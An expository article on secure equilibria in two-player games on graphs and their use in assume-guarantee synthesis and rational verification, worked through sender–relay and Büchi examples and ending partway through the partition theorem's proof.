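# Secure equilibria in games on graphs: what they are and why they were proposed for verifying systems of several components

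## Games on graphs, Nash equilibrium and the definition of a secure equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can improve their own result by changing strategy alone. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player can also worsen another player's result by changing strategy alone without worsening their own. Computer scientists use secure equilibria in formal verification, where they prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements, and in synthesis, where they construct a program automatically from those requirements.

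Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced secure equilibria in *Games with Secure Equilibria*, presented at the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS) in 2004. They published an extended version in a conference volume in 2005 and a journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2006. They had in mind systems in which several components run side by side, each with its own requirements.

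### Two components, two specifications

Suppose a sender and a relay share a small network. The sender has one message to deliver. The relay receives messages and can pass them on, and its buffer jams if it holds a message for too long. Each component has a specification, a precise statement of what it must achieve. The sender's specification is that the message eventually reaches its destination. The relay's specification is that its buffer never jams, with no requirement about delivery. Different teams wrote the two programs, and the sender's team wants a proof that the sender will succeed once both are running.

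The usual method treats everything outside the component as a single opponent, the environment, whose only aim is to make the component fail. This makes the problem a zero-sum game, in which one side succeeds exactly when the other fails. A strategy that wins against this opponent is a program that meets its specification whatever the environment does. In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger credit Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi with posing the synthesis problem in settings that reduce to such games, and Michael Rabin, and Büchi together with Lawrence Landweber, with solving it.

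A hostile opponent is the right model for some systems. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) describes a hydroelectric dam whose control program decides when to release water, while the opponent decides when it rains and when the grid requests power. Once the water is high, the opponent can choose rain and cause a flood, so the program wins only if it always releases water before the level gets that high. Treating the weather as hostile is a convenient way to express that the dam must be safe in every kind of weather.

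The same method shows that the sender cannot guarantee success, because an opponent in control of the relay can let the buffer jam or throw the message away, and the sender cannot prevent either. But a relay that jams violates its own specification, so the sender's team need not guard against it. Chatterjee and colleagues call the zero-sum model "often naive" on these grounds. A component's environment typically consists of other components, and their specifications seldom contradict one another. In a common case, each component only has to keep some local property true at all times. A worst-case proof may then fail simply because it has to cover much that no correct environment would do.

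The worst-case approach is still the traditional one, as Asta and Avni note in *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (2026). In their example, a warehouse owner adds a second delivery robot to the one already at work. The worst-case approach assumes that the first robot will try to collide with the second, but the real one does not, and the owner may even know how it plans its routes. Asta and Avni therefore assume that the opponent follows an unknown strategy from a known list. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) describes another refinement, in which the system and the environment each consist of several players with individual objectives. Secure equilibrium belongs to this second line of work. It requires knowing the other component's specification, but not how that component behaves.

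The other extreme is to assume that the components cooperate fully and look for one pair of programs that together satisfy both specifications, such as a sender that hands over its message and a relay that forwards it. The proof then covers only that pair. If the relay is replaced with one that never jams but discards long messages, the sender may fail, although the new relay meets its specification. In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) reject full cooperation for a similar reason, arguing that one process cannot count on the other to help it.

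They describe the situation between the two extremes as *conditionally competitive*. Each process first tries to satisfy its own specification, and tries to violate the other's only where this does not compromise its own. In the relay example, this rules out jamming, but the relay may still drop the message. The second aim is there because the sender's team does not know which of the many correct relays will be running. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), such a solution still works if one process is replaced by another implementation, as long as the replacement does not violate its own specification.

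Engineers already called proofs of this form assume-guarantee reasoning. Such a proof establishes that a component meets its specification provided that the other components meet theirs. Chatterjee and colleagues gave this reasoning a setting in game theory, where by their account nobody had yet studied it. It is less clear how often the weaker kind of proof is enough. They wrote that it "often suffices" in the abstracts of 2004 and 2005, but "sometimes" in the abstract of the 2006 journal version. The relay that drops messages shows one way it can fall short.

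### The game behind the example

A *game graph* is a directed graph (a set of vertices with one-way edges between them) in which each vertex belongs to one of the players. A token starts on one vertex. At each step, the player who owns the token's current vertex chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the game goes on forever.

The sender and the relay can be modelled as a game on a graph with six vertices. The token begins on *start*, which belongs to the sender, player 1, who can move it to *handed over* or *kept*. *Handed over* belongs to the relay, player 2, who can move the token to *delivered*, *dropped* or *jammed*. Each of the remaining four vertices has only an edge back to itself, so the token stays there once it arrives.

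A *play* is the infinite path that the token takes. In this game, one play is *start*, *handed over*, *delivered*, *delivered*, and so on. Real systems eventually stop, but as Brice explains, it is hard to bound the number of requests a dam will receive over its lifetime, and with infinite paths the modeller doesn't have to choose a bound.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's next move after every possible history that ends on one of that player's vertices. "Hand the message over" is a strategy for the sender, and "forward whatever arrives" is one for the relay. In this example each player moves at most once, so the sender has two strategies and the relay has three. In larger games the token may visit the same vertex many times, and a strategy can give a different move on each visit, depending on what the other player has done since the last one. Both players see the entire history.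 A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player, and since nothing happens by chance, it determines exactly one play.

An *objective* is a player's specification in mathematical form, given as the set of plays that count as success for that player. The sender has a *reachability* objective, which is to visit a target (here *delivered*) at least once. The relay has a *safety* objective, which is never to leave a safe set of vertices (here, all of them except *jammed*). Two other kinds suit systems that have to keep doing something. A *Büchi* objective is to visit a target infinitely often, as when a relay must keep returning to its idle state. A *parity* objective assigns a number to every vertex and counts a play as a success if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Parity objectives can express every *ω-regular* objective, meaning every objective on infinite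 paths that a finite automaton can recognise, and this covers the specifications that engineers usually write.

The *payoff* of a player is 1 if the play belongs to the player's objective and 0 if it does not. A *payoff profile* lists the payoffs in order, so (0,1) means that the sender fails and the relay succeeds. The whole game fits in a small table:

| | Relay forwards | Relay drops | Relay jams |
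|---|---|---|---|
| Sender hands over | (1,1) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| Sender keeps | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) |

The bottom row is constant because the relay's plan makes no difference if the message never arrives.

### What Nash equilibrium leaves out

A strategy profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can raise their own payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Chatterjee and Henzinger explain in their survey why turn-based games like this one always have a Nash equilibrium, even with far more complicated objectives. Each player can threaten to punish anyone who deviates by switching to the strategy that best prevents the deviator from meeting their objective. The threat deters deviation because players notice it at once.

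Four of the six profiles in the table are Nash equilibria. If the sender hands over the message and the relay forwards it, both have payoff 1 and neither can do better. If the relay drops the message, the relay wins and the sender loses whatever it does, so handing over and keeping both give an equilibrium. In the fourth, the sender keeps the message and the relay plans to jam if it ever receives one. The sender gains nothing by handing over, because the message would not arrive. The relay never has to carry out its plan and already has payoff 1.

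In the first of these, both specifications hold, but the relay could drop the message and still get a payoff of 1, so its payoff gives it no reason to keep forwarding. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating. A player may still be able to harm another through a deviation that leaves its own payoff unchanged. Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025), in *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, identify this as the weakness of Nash equilibrium in synthesis, because a component outside the designer's control can interfere with the system whenever doing so does not lower its own payoff. Chatterjee writes in *Secure Equilibria and Assume-guarantee Synthesis*, the summary of a talk, that for systems of several processes the zero-sum game is too strong and the Nash equilibrium is too weak.

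### The second preference

Chatterjee and colleagues repair the weakness by changing what the players prefer. Each player still wants the highest possible payoff. Between two outcomes that give the player the same payoff, the player now prefers the one in which the opponent gets less. Formally, the payoff profile (v1, v2) is worse for player 1 than (v1′, v2′) if

v1 < v1′, or v1 = v1′ and v2 > v2′.

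For player 2 the roles are reversed: (v1, v2) is worse than (v1′, v2′) if v2 < v2′, or if v2 = v2′ and v1 > v1′. Mathematicians call such an order *lexicographic* because dictionaries also compare the second letters of words only when the first letters agree. With win-or-lose payoffs, player 1 ranks the four possible outcomes, from best to worst, as (1,0), (1,1), (0,0), (0,1). Player 2 ranks them (0,1), (1,1), (0,0), (1,0). Although each player's second preference is to lower the other's payoff, both rank (1,1) above (0,0).

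A *secure equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which no player can reach an outcome that ranks higher in their lexicographic order by changing only their own strategy. It is a Nash equilibrium under these lexicographic preferences instead of the original ones.

In the example, this removes two of the four Nash equilibria. If the sender hands over the message and the relay forwards it, the relay can switch to dropping it and move the outcome from (1,1) to (0,1), which the relay prefers. If the sender keeps the message because the relay threatens to jam, the sender can hand it over anyway. The sender still loses, but the buffer jams and the outcome moves from (0,1) to (0,0), which the sender prefers. The two equilibria in which the relay drops the message remain. Both have the payoff profile (0,1), so the only secure outcome is that the relay succeeds and the sender does not.

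When payoffs are 0 or 1, a single number can represent both preferences. For player 1, 2·v1 − v2 takes the values 2, 1, 0 and −1 on the four outcomes, from most to least preferred, so a Nash equilibrium for payoffs adjusted in this way is a secure equilibrium for the original ones. This does not extend to payoffs that may be any real number, because even the smallest gain for player 1 must outweigh every change in the opponent's payoff, and no fixed weight achieves this in all games. Chatterjee and colleagues make the general point that no uniform change to the payoff functions can replace the lexicographic order.

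### The equivalent form and its proof

The word "secure" comes from an equivalent definition that does not use lexicographic preferences. A strategy profile is *secure* if any change of strategy by one player that lowers the other player's payoff also lowers their own. If the payoffs are (v1, v2) under the profile and (v1′, v2′) after player 2 alone changes strategy, the condition on player 2 is that v1′ < v1 implies v2′ < v2. The condition on player 1 is the same with the players' roles exchanged. A profile is a secure equilibrium exactly when it is both secure and a Nash equilibrium.

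Suppose first that no player can improve in the lexicographic order. A higher payoff of one's own is always a lexicographic improvement, so no player can raise their own payoff by switching strategy alone, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose player 2 makes a switch that lowers player 1's payoff. Player 2's payoff cannot rise, as just shown, and it cannot stay the same, because an equal payoff for player 2 and a lower one for player 1 would be a lexicographic improvement. So player 2's payoff falls, which is the condition for security.

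For the converse, suppose that the profile is a Nash equilibrium and secure, and let player 2 make any switch. By the Nash condition, v2′ is at most v2. If it is lower, player 2 is worse off. If it is equal, player 1's payoff cannot have fallen, because the profile is secure and player 2's payoff would then have fallen too. The switch is therefore no improvement for player 2, who gets the same payoff without hurting player 1. The argument for player 1 is the same with the roles exchanged. Chatterjee and colleagues write out only this second half of the proof in the 2005 version; the first half follows directly from the definitions.

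Both conditions are necessary. If the sender hands over and the relay jams, the payoffs are (0,0). This profile is trivially secure because neither payoff can go any lower, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, since the relay can stop jamming and win. The profile in which the relay forwards is a Nash equilibrium but is not secure.

CASSTING, a European research project, describes the difference between Nash and secure equilibria in terms of best responses, meaning strategies that do at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium every player plays a best response, but a player may have several and can switch between them without lowering their own payoff. In a secure equilibrium, switching this way cannot lower the opponent's payoff.

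### A contract that needs no court

Chatterjee and colleagues interpret a secure equilibrium as an enforceable contract. The players agree on a strategy profile, and each one who keeps to it knows that a selfish breach by the other cannot hurt them, because any breach that lowers their payoff also lowers the payoff of the player who commits it. The strategies include this penalty, so no outside authority has to enforce the agreement.

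On this reading, the relay's promise to forward the message is not an enforceable contract, and the fault lies in the relay's specification. Suppose its designers also require the relay to obtain a delivery receipt, which exists only if the message arrives. Every entry in the table except the first then becomes (0,0). A relay that drops the message now fails its own specification as well as the sender's, so forwarding is secure. The sender's team can rely on the relay to forward the message without knowing anything else about it.

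How much the contract protects a player depends on what the other player has to lose. A player who already has payoff 0 under the contract cannot be deterred by a further loss, so the other player's success must not depend on what this player does. The relay's success is therefore secure when it plans to drop the message, which keeps its buffer clear whatever the sender does. It is insecure when the relay plans to jam and relies on the sender to keep the message. The contract also does not protect against a player who accepts a loss in order to inflict one, because the definition assumes that no player prefers to do this.

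An enforceable contract is not necessarily a good one. In an example from Brice, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can sign a document, and each earns money if and only if both sign. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium, but so is neither ever signing, because a single signature changes nothing. Both equilibria are secure, since the two always earn the same and neither can hurt the other without losing too. The second assumes, oddly, that Barthélémy would refuse to sign even after Adélaïde had signed, which game theorists call a non-credible threat. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a different refinement of Nash equilibrium, excludes such threats by requiring that the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history. Secure equilibrium has another purpose and does not exclude them.

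### Existence, and the choice of a hostile second preference

Not every game has a secure equilibrium, even among matrix games, in which the two players choose once and at the same time. Suppose one player chooses the top or bottom row of a table and the other chooses the left or right column. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are (3,3) at top left, (1,3) at top right, (2,1) at bottom left and (2,0) at bottom right. The only Nash equilibrium is top left, and it is not secure, because the column player can move to the right, keep a payoff of 3 and reduce the row player's payoff to 1. Chatterjee and colleagues use a different matrix to make this point, but theirs does have a secure equilibrium, at the entry (2,2). Other matrix games have more than one. With (2,1) at top left, (1,2) at bottom right and (0,0) elsewhere, both of the nonzero entries are secure equilibria, and each player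 prefers a different one.

Neither problem arises for two players on a game graph with win-or-lose payoffs. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every starting vertex has at least one secure equilibrium, and that the secure equilibria always include a payoff profile that both players rank at least as high as all the others. In the signing game this profile is (1,1). The theorem holds for all *Borel* objectives, a very broad class that includes every ω-regular objective.

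The uniqueness of the best outcome is also an argument for the hostile second preference over a friendly one, under which a player whose own payoff is settled would like the other to succeed. "Games with Secure Equilibria" shows with a small game that this uniqueness can fail under friendly preferences. Player 1 can either pass the token to player 2 or end the play at player 2's target. Player 2 can either pass it back or end the play at player 1's target. Under friendly preferences there are two equilibrium outcomes, one in which player 2 lets player 1 win and one in which player 1 lets player 2 win. Neither is better for both players, so a designer would have to choose between them on other grounds. Under hostile preferences neither outcome is an equilibrium, because the player who lets the other win could keep passing the token without doing any worse. The token goes back and forth forever,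 and both players lose.

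## A reachability game whose only secure outcome is that both players lose

In the sender–relay game, the relay could succeed whatever the sender did. Chatterjee and colleagues begin their examples with a game in which neither player can succeed without the other. Its only secure equilibrium has payoffs (0,0).

The token starts on vertex s0. Player 1 owns s0 and moves the token to s1 or s2. Player 2 owns s1 and moves the token to s3 or s4. Once the token reaches s2, s3 or s4, it stays there. Player 1's objective is to reach s4, and player 2's is to reach s3 or s4.

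This can be read as a variant of the sender and the relay. The sender hands the message over (s1) or keeps it (s2), and the relay then drops it (s3) or forwards it (s4). Jamming is no longer possible. The relay's specification is also different, since it must now process a message, and dropping one counts as processing it. There are four strategy profiles:

| Sender | Relay's plan | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? | Switch that some player prefers |
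|---|---|---|---|---|
| hands over | forwards | (1,1) | yes | relay drops, giving (0,1) |
| hands over | drops | (0,1) | yes | sender keeps, giving (0,0) |
| keeps | drops | (0,0) | yes | none |
| keeps | forwards | (0,0) | no | sender hands over, giving (1,1) |

The last column uses the lexicographic preferences, in which each player breaks ties against the other. Three of the profiles are Nash equilibria. The fourth is not, because the sender can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by handing over a message that the relay would forward. The 2005 version of the founding paper mistakenly counts all four as Nash equilibria and swaps the players' names when it describes the switches in the first two rows, but its conclusion is correct.

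If the relay forwards, it could drop the message instead, still succeed, and make the sender fail. If the relay drops the message, the sender fails whether or not it hands the message over, so it prefers to keep the message and make the relay fail too. That leaves the profile in which the sender keeps the message and the relay plans to drop it. The sender has no reason to hand the message over, and the relay would change nothing by planning to forward it, since no message arrives.

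Working backwards gives the same answer. At s1 the relay chooses between (0,1) and (1,1) and prefers (0,1). At s0 the sender therefore chooses between (0,1) and (0,0) and prefers (0,0).

In the earlier game, a relay that received nothing still kept its buffer clear, so the payoffs were (0,1) if the sender kept the message. Here they are (0,0), and the relay's success depends on a sender whose own payoff can't fall any further. As in the earlier game, (1,1) would be secure if the specification required delivery.

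### What changes when the players choose at the same time

One can also write this game as a matrix, with the sender choosing a row and the relay choosing a column at the same moment. The row for keeping the message then contains (0,0) twice, because the relay's plan has no effect on a message it never gets. In a matrix game nothing forces two entries to agree like this. Changing one of them to (1,0) gives the following game:

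| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| Bottom | (0,0) | (1,0) |

This matrix has two Nash equilibria, top left and bottom right, and neither is secure. At top left, the column player can move right, still win, and make the row player lose. At bottom right, the column player is losing anyway and can move left so that the row player loses too. The other two cells are not Nash equilibria, because the row player loses there and can win by switching rows. The earlier example of a matrix without a secure equilibrium used payoffs up to 3, but this one uses only wins and losses.

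The trouble disappears if one player moves first and the other sees the move. If the row player moves first, the column player answers top with right, giving (0,1), and bottom with left, giving (0,0). The row player prefers (0,0) and plays bottom, so both lose. If the column player moves first, the row player answers left with top, giving (1,1), and right with bottom, giving (1,0). The column player plays left, and both win. Each order has exactly one secure outcome, although the payoffs in the four cells are the same in both. This agrees with the existence theorem for two-player graph games.

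### Is it reasonable to prefer the other's failure?

An obvious objection to the result of the founding game is that nobody designs a relay to spite a sender. The outcome (1,1) satisfies both specifications and is a Nash equilibrium, yet the definition rejects it in favour of one in which both components fail. The sender's choice to keep looks especially strange, because handing over never leaves it worse off and is better if the relay forwards. A sender that cared only about delivery would hand over, and approaches based on admissible strategies, which exclude dominated choices, require it to do so.

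Chatterjee and colleagues use the second preference to represent the many correct relays that might be running, not to describe what components want. In the original game, these relays include one that drops every message, so the sender's team cannot prove that a message it hands over will arrive. (1,1) should therefore be rejected as a guarantee for the sender.

This reply seems to justify only half of the result. A sender that keeps the message fails its own specification, so it is not a correct sender. The sender's objective holds only on the play that ends with delivery, and the relay succeeds on that play too. The relay's team can therefore already prove that the relay succeeds whenever the sender does.

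The sender keeps the message only after a hostile relay has made the sender's failure certain. The outcome (0,0) therefore means that no agreement under which either component succeeds is self-enforcing, not that two correct components are acting as harmfully as they can. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the only rational behaviour here is to "deny each other's objectives", but this holds only for players who have the hostile second preference.

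The preference looks more sensible in another of their matrix games. The row player can choose a top row with payoffs (0,0) and (1,0), or a bottom row with (½,½) in both columns. There are two Nash equilibria. At top right, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 0, but the column player could move left and reduce the row player's payoff to 0 without changing their own. At bottom left, each player gets ½, and this equilibrium is the only secure one because neither player can lower the other's payoff without lowering their own. It gives the row player less than top right does, but that payoff doesn't depend on which column an indifferent opponent chooses.

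If each player's second preference is to help the other rather than harm them, the result of the original game is reversed. A relay that planned to drop the message would forward it, and a sender that planned to keep it would hand it over, so the only remaining outcome is (1,1), where both players win. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a cooperative equilibrium, and it looks like the better concept for this game. However, its best outcome is not always unique, as in the token-passing game, which has two incomparable outcomes. It also makes the sender's team rely on goodwill that it cannot check.

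### Rational synthesis: an environment with goals and no spite

A designer can also leave the ties unbroken. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) models the environment as agents that pursue their own objectives and are indifferent to everything else. The designer supplies a temporal-logic formula for the system and one for each agent, and the algorithm returns a program for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The system's formula must hold if all the agents follow these suggestions. With the system's program fixed, the agents' strategies must also form an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium.

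One example is a file-sharing network with two agents. Each wants to download infinitely often and has no interest in uploading, but one can download only while the other uploads. Neither can guarantee its goal against a hostile partner. Suppose agent 0 announces that it will upload at the first step and from then on copy what agent 1 did one step earlier. If agent 1 stops uploading for good, agent 0 stops as well and the downloads end, so agent 1 can reach its goal only by letting agent 0 reach its own. If both play this way, the profile is also secure, because neither can keep the other from its goal without failing to reach its own.

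Fisman and colleagues criticise secure equilibrium for not distinguishing the system, which the designer controls, from the agents, which the designer does not. They also found it unclear how to extend the concept beyond two players, although the 2005 paper defines it for any number of players.

Their own definition has a weakness, which Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, point out. It assumes that the agents will follow the suggested strategies rather than others that serve them equally well. Sometimes the designer has no way to send them a suggestion at all. They therefore define a "strong" version, which later work calls non-cooperative, in which the algorithm returns only a program for the system. That program must satisfy the system's formula in every equilibrium that the agents might settle on. Writing π0 for the system's program, π1 to πn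 for the agents' strategies and φ0 for the system's objective, the problems compare as follows:

- Classical synthesis: there is a π0 such that φ0 holds for all π1, …, πn.
- Cooperative rational synthesis: there are π0, π1, …, πn such that π1, …, πn are in equilibrium given π0, and φ0 holds.
- Non-cooperative rational synthesis: there is a π0 such that φ0 holds for all π1, …, πn that are in equilibrium given π0.

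In another file-sharing example, the cooperative problem has a solution and the non-cooperative one does not. The system allows an agent to download only if the other agent uploaded one step before, and its goal is for both agents to upload infinitely often. If the designer suggests the copying strategy to both agents, everyone succeeds. But two agents that never upload are also in equilibrium, since neither can obtain a download by changing its own behaviour. The system then fails even though neither agent aims to harm it.

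Applied to the founding game, the two versions give these verdicts on the four possible programs:

| Program the designer fixes | Best responses of the other player | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender hands over | relay forwards or drops | succeeds | fails |
| Sender keeps | any | fails | fails |
| Relay forwards | sender hands over | succeeds | succeeds |
| Relay drops | sender hands over or keeps | succeeds | fails |

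For the sender's designer, the non-cooperative version gives the same result as the hostile tie-break. This always holds when the environment is a single agent and payoffs are win-or-lose, because checking every best response amounts to checking the one that is worst for the system. The designer can therefore be just as cautious without assuming that anyone is malicious.

The relay's designer, however, has a selfish reason to build a relay that forwards, even though the relay loses nothing by dropping a message once it has arrived. If the relay forwards, the sender has a reason to hand the message over, and the relay succeeds in every equilibrium. If it drops, the sender is indifferent and may keep the message. Secure equilibrium does not capture the designer's reason, because it lets the relay change its strategy while the sender's stays fixed. In rational synthesis, the system commits to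 its program. Even a sender that broke ties by harming the relay would hand the message to a relay committed to forwarding, since it prefers (1,1) to (0,0). Whether (1,1) is a reasonable prediction thus depends on whether the sender can count on the relay's program staying the same.

Kupferman and colleagues also observe that, with win-or-lose payoffs, an agent whose objective fails anyway has no incentive to follow any particular strategy. The sender is in this position when the relay drops messages. They therefore allow a specification to contain several formulas and assign a whole-number reward to each combination of formulas that holds. Suppose the sender earned 2 if its message was delivered, 1 if it handed the message over and the relay dropped it, and 0 if it kept the message. It would then hand the message over even to a hostile relay, and in the secure equilibrium the relay would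 succeed while the sender earned 1.

Kupferman and colleagues show that cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete, even though a non-cooperative algorithm has to consider every equilibrium. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, but classical synthesis from temporal logic is in the same class, so taking the agents' goals into account does not make the worst case harder. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) studies the non-cooperative problem for agents whose strategies must remain in equilibrium after every history. This requirement makes no difference in the founding game, because the environment moves at most once.

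### Checking a program that already exists

Often the program already exists. Rational verification keeps it fixed and checks whether its specification holds in every equilibrium among the other players, who have goals of their own. Brice motivates this with a self-driving car that must not kill anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage, so a useful analysis has to assume that the other drivers want something else. Of the four programs in the founding game, only the relay that forwards passes rational verification.

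*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) reduces the problem to deciding whether every equilibrium of a single larger game meets the specification. Each vertex of the larger game pairs a vertex of the original graph with a memory state of the program, so the program's decisions become part of the graph. For parity objectives and Nash equilibria, the problem is coNP-complete. If a program is faulty, a short description of one equilibrium in which it fails proves the fault, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds such a description or shows that none exists.

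A condition on every equilibrium holds trivially if no equilibrium exists. Brice and colleagues show that this can happen with subgame-perfect equilibria in games where payoffs are long-run averages. A program that always earns 0 can pass a test that requires a payoff above 1, because the other players have no equilibrium response. This problem does not arise with parity objectives, because an equilibrium response always exists. For games where it does arise, Brice and colleagues propose testing the program against responses that come as close to equilibrium as the game allows.

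*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) allows much more general preferences. For each player, an automaton reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. Such an automaton can express the hostile lexicographic order for ω-regular objectives, because that order depends only on which objectives each play satisfies. A Nash equilibrium under this order is a secure equilibrium. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for these general preferences, meaning that it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but is as hard as any problem with that property. The same holds for cooperative rational synthesis and for cooperative and non-cooperative verification. Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it for all preferences of this kind. The algorithm of Kupferman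 and colleagues still works for win-or-lose objectives in temporal logic.

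## A game of repeated visits in which both players win because each can retaliate

In the founding game, the relay moves last. If it drops the message, the sender cannot respond and so cannot enforce a promise to forward. If the two dealt with each other repeatedly, the sender could stop handing over messages after the relay dropped one. Chatterjee and colleagues' second example is a game that allows such responses, and both players can win it.

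The graph has five vertices:

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | player 2 | s2 or s3 |
| s1 | player 2 | s0 or s2 |
| s2 | player 1 | s0, s3 or s4 |
| s3 | no choice | stays on s3 |
| s4 | no choice | s1 |

Both players have Büchi objectives. Player 1 needs the token to visit s0 infinitely often, and player 2 needs it to visit s4 infinitely often. The token starts on s0. The game can model two programs that share a machine, where program 1 has its turn at s0, program 2 has its turn at s4, and s3 is a permanent shutdown.

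Both players can win by moving the token around the cycle s0, s2, s4, s1 and back to s0. This requires player 2 to cooperate at s0 and s1, and player 1 to cooperate at s2.

Each player also has a shortcut that stops the other from winning. Player 1 can move from s2 straight back to s0. If player 2 does not respond, the token alternates between s0 and s2, and the payoffs are (1,0). Player 2 can move from s1 to s2 and skip s0. The token then cycles through s2, s4 and s1, and the payoffs are (0,1). Under the lexicographic preferences, each player prefers their own shortcut to the cooperative cycle.

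The players stay on the cycle because each can end it by moving the token to s3. Player 1 moves from s2 to s4 if the token has visited s0 since it was last on s2, and to s3 otherwise. Player 2 always moves from s1 to s0, and moves from s0 to s2 if the token has visited s4 since it was last on s0, and to s3 otherwise. On the first visits to s2 and s0 there is nothing to check, so both players cooperate.

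Suppose player 2 plays this way and player 1 plays any strategy. If the token visits s0 infinitely often, player 2 never shut the machine down, so the token visited s4 between any two visits to s0. Player 1 therefore cannot win unless player 2 wins too. The same argument works with the roles exchanged, because the token can reach s4 only through s2. A player who takes a shortcut loses along with the other player, so the profile is a secure equilibrium with payoffs (1,1).

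### Four Nash equilibria, two of them secure

Every payoff profile occurs in some Nash equilibrium of this game:

| Player 1 at s2 | Player 2 | Play | Payoffs | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4, or s3 after a shortcut | s1 to s0; s0 to s2, or to s3 after a shortcut | s0, s2, s4, s1, s0, … | (1,1) | yes |
| always s0 | s0 always to s2 | s0, s2, s0, s2, … | (1,0) | no: player 2 can move to s3 |
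| always s4 | s1 always to s2; s0 to s2 once, then to s3 | s0, s2, s4, s1, s2, s4, s1, … | (0,1) | no: player 1 can move to s3 |
| always s3 | s0 always to s3 | s0, s3, s3, … | (0,0) | yes |

The 2005 version of the founding paper gives the payoff profile in the second row as (0,1), but it should be (1,0) because the play visits s0 forever and never reaches s4. The paper is still correct that only (0,0) and (1,1) are secure, and both players prefer (1,1).

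The first row depends on a severe threat. A player who retaliates by moving to s3 also loses their own objective, although after a single shortcut both players could still win by going back to the cycle. A secure equilibrium can depend on such a threat, as in the signing game, but the threat need not be so strict. Player 2 could let player 1 take the shortcut ten times in a row before retaliating, and player 1 still could not win without letting the token reach s4 infinitely often.

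Player 1 doesn't need the shutdown to retaliate. After player 2 skips s0, player 1 can always move from s2 to s0 and never visit s4 again. Player 2 then loses, and player 1 may even win. Deleting the edge from s2 to s3 would therefore leave (1,1) secure, but deleting the edge from s0 to s3 would make it insecure, because player 2 would have no answer to player 1's shortcut and player 1 could force (1,0).

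### Strongly winning and retaliating strategies

Chatterjee and colleagues build their theory of two-player games on two kinds of strategy. A *strongly winning* strategy for player 1 guarantees that player 1 wins and player 2 loses, whatever player 2 does. A *retaliating* strategy for player 1 guarantees that if player 2 wins, player 1 wins too. Player 2's strategies are defined the same way, with the roles exchanged.

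A retaliating strategy does not guarantee that its owner wins. In the Büchi game, always moving to s3 is a retaliating strategy because it prevents the other player from winning. If both players use retaliating strategies, they either both win or both lose.

Player 2's strategy is retaliating if it guarantees ¬φ1 ∨ φ2. This is the negation of φ1 ∧ ¬φ2, which player 1 needs for a strong win, so player 2 has a retaliating strategy only where player 1 has no strongly winning one. The converse, that player 2 has a retaliating strategy wherever player 1 has no strongly winning one, is much harder to prove. It follows from Borel determinacy, which Donald Martin proved in 1975. By this theorem, for every game graph, starting vertex and Borel objective φ, either player 1 has a strategy that guarantees φ or player 2 has a strategy that guarantees ¬φ.

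### The partition theorem

Chatterjee and colleagues use these strategies to sort the vertices of any two-player game into four sets, according to what happens when the game starts there:

- W10: player 1 has a strongly winning strategy.
- W01: player 2 has a strongly winning strategy.
- W11: both players have retaliating strategies, and some pair of them makes both players win.
- W00: both players have retaliating strategies, and every pair of them makes both players lose.

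They prove that every vertex belongs to exactly one of the four sets W10, W01, W11 and W00. Take a vertex outside W10 and W01. Since player 1 has no strongly winning strategy from it, determinacy gives player 2 a strategy that guarantees ¬φ1 ∨ φ2, which is a retaliating strategy. By the same argument, player 1 has one too. When both players use retaliating strategies, the payoffs can only be (1,1) or (0,0). If some pair of these strategies gives (1,1), the vertex is in W11. Otherwise it is in W00.

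The sets do not overlap. No vertex is in both W10 and W01, because the two strongly winning strategies would produce contradictory results when played against each other. A vertex in W10 is not in W11 or W00, because player 2 has no retaliating strategy there. The same holds for W01, where player 1 has none.

In a zero-sum game φ2 is ¬φ1, so W10 and W01 are the sets of vertices from which player 1 and player 2 win, respectively. W11 is empty because the players cannot both win, and W00 is empty by determinacy. Determinacy is thus a special case of the partition theorem.

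### Why there is always one best secure outcome

Each set's label is also the payoff profile of the best secure equilibrium from every vertex in that set. The proof covers the sets one at a time.

From a vertex in W10, player 1's strongly winning strategy forms a secure equilibrium with any strategy of player 2, because player 1 gets their favourite outcome, (1,0), and player 2 cannot change it. No other outcome is secure, because player 1 could switch to the strongly winning strategy and do better. The same holds for W01 with the roles exchanged.

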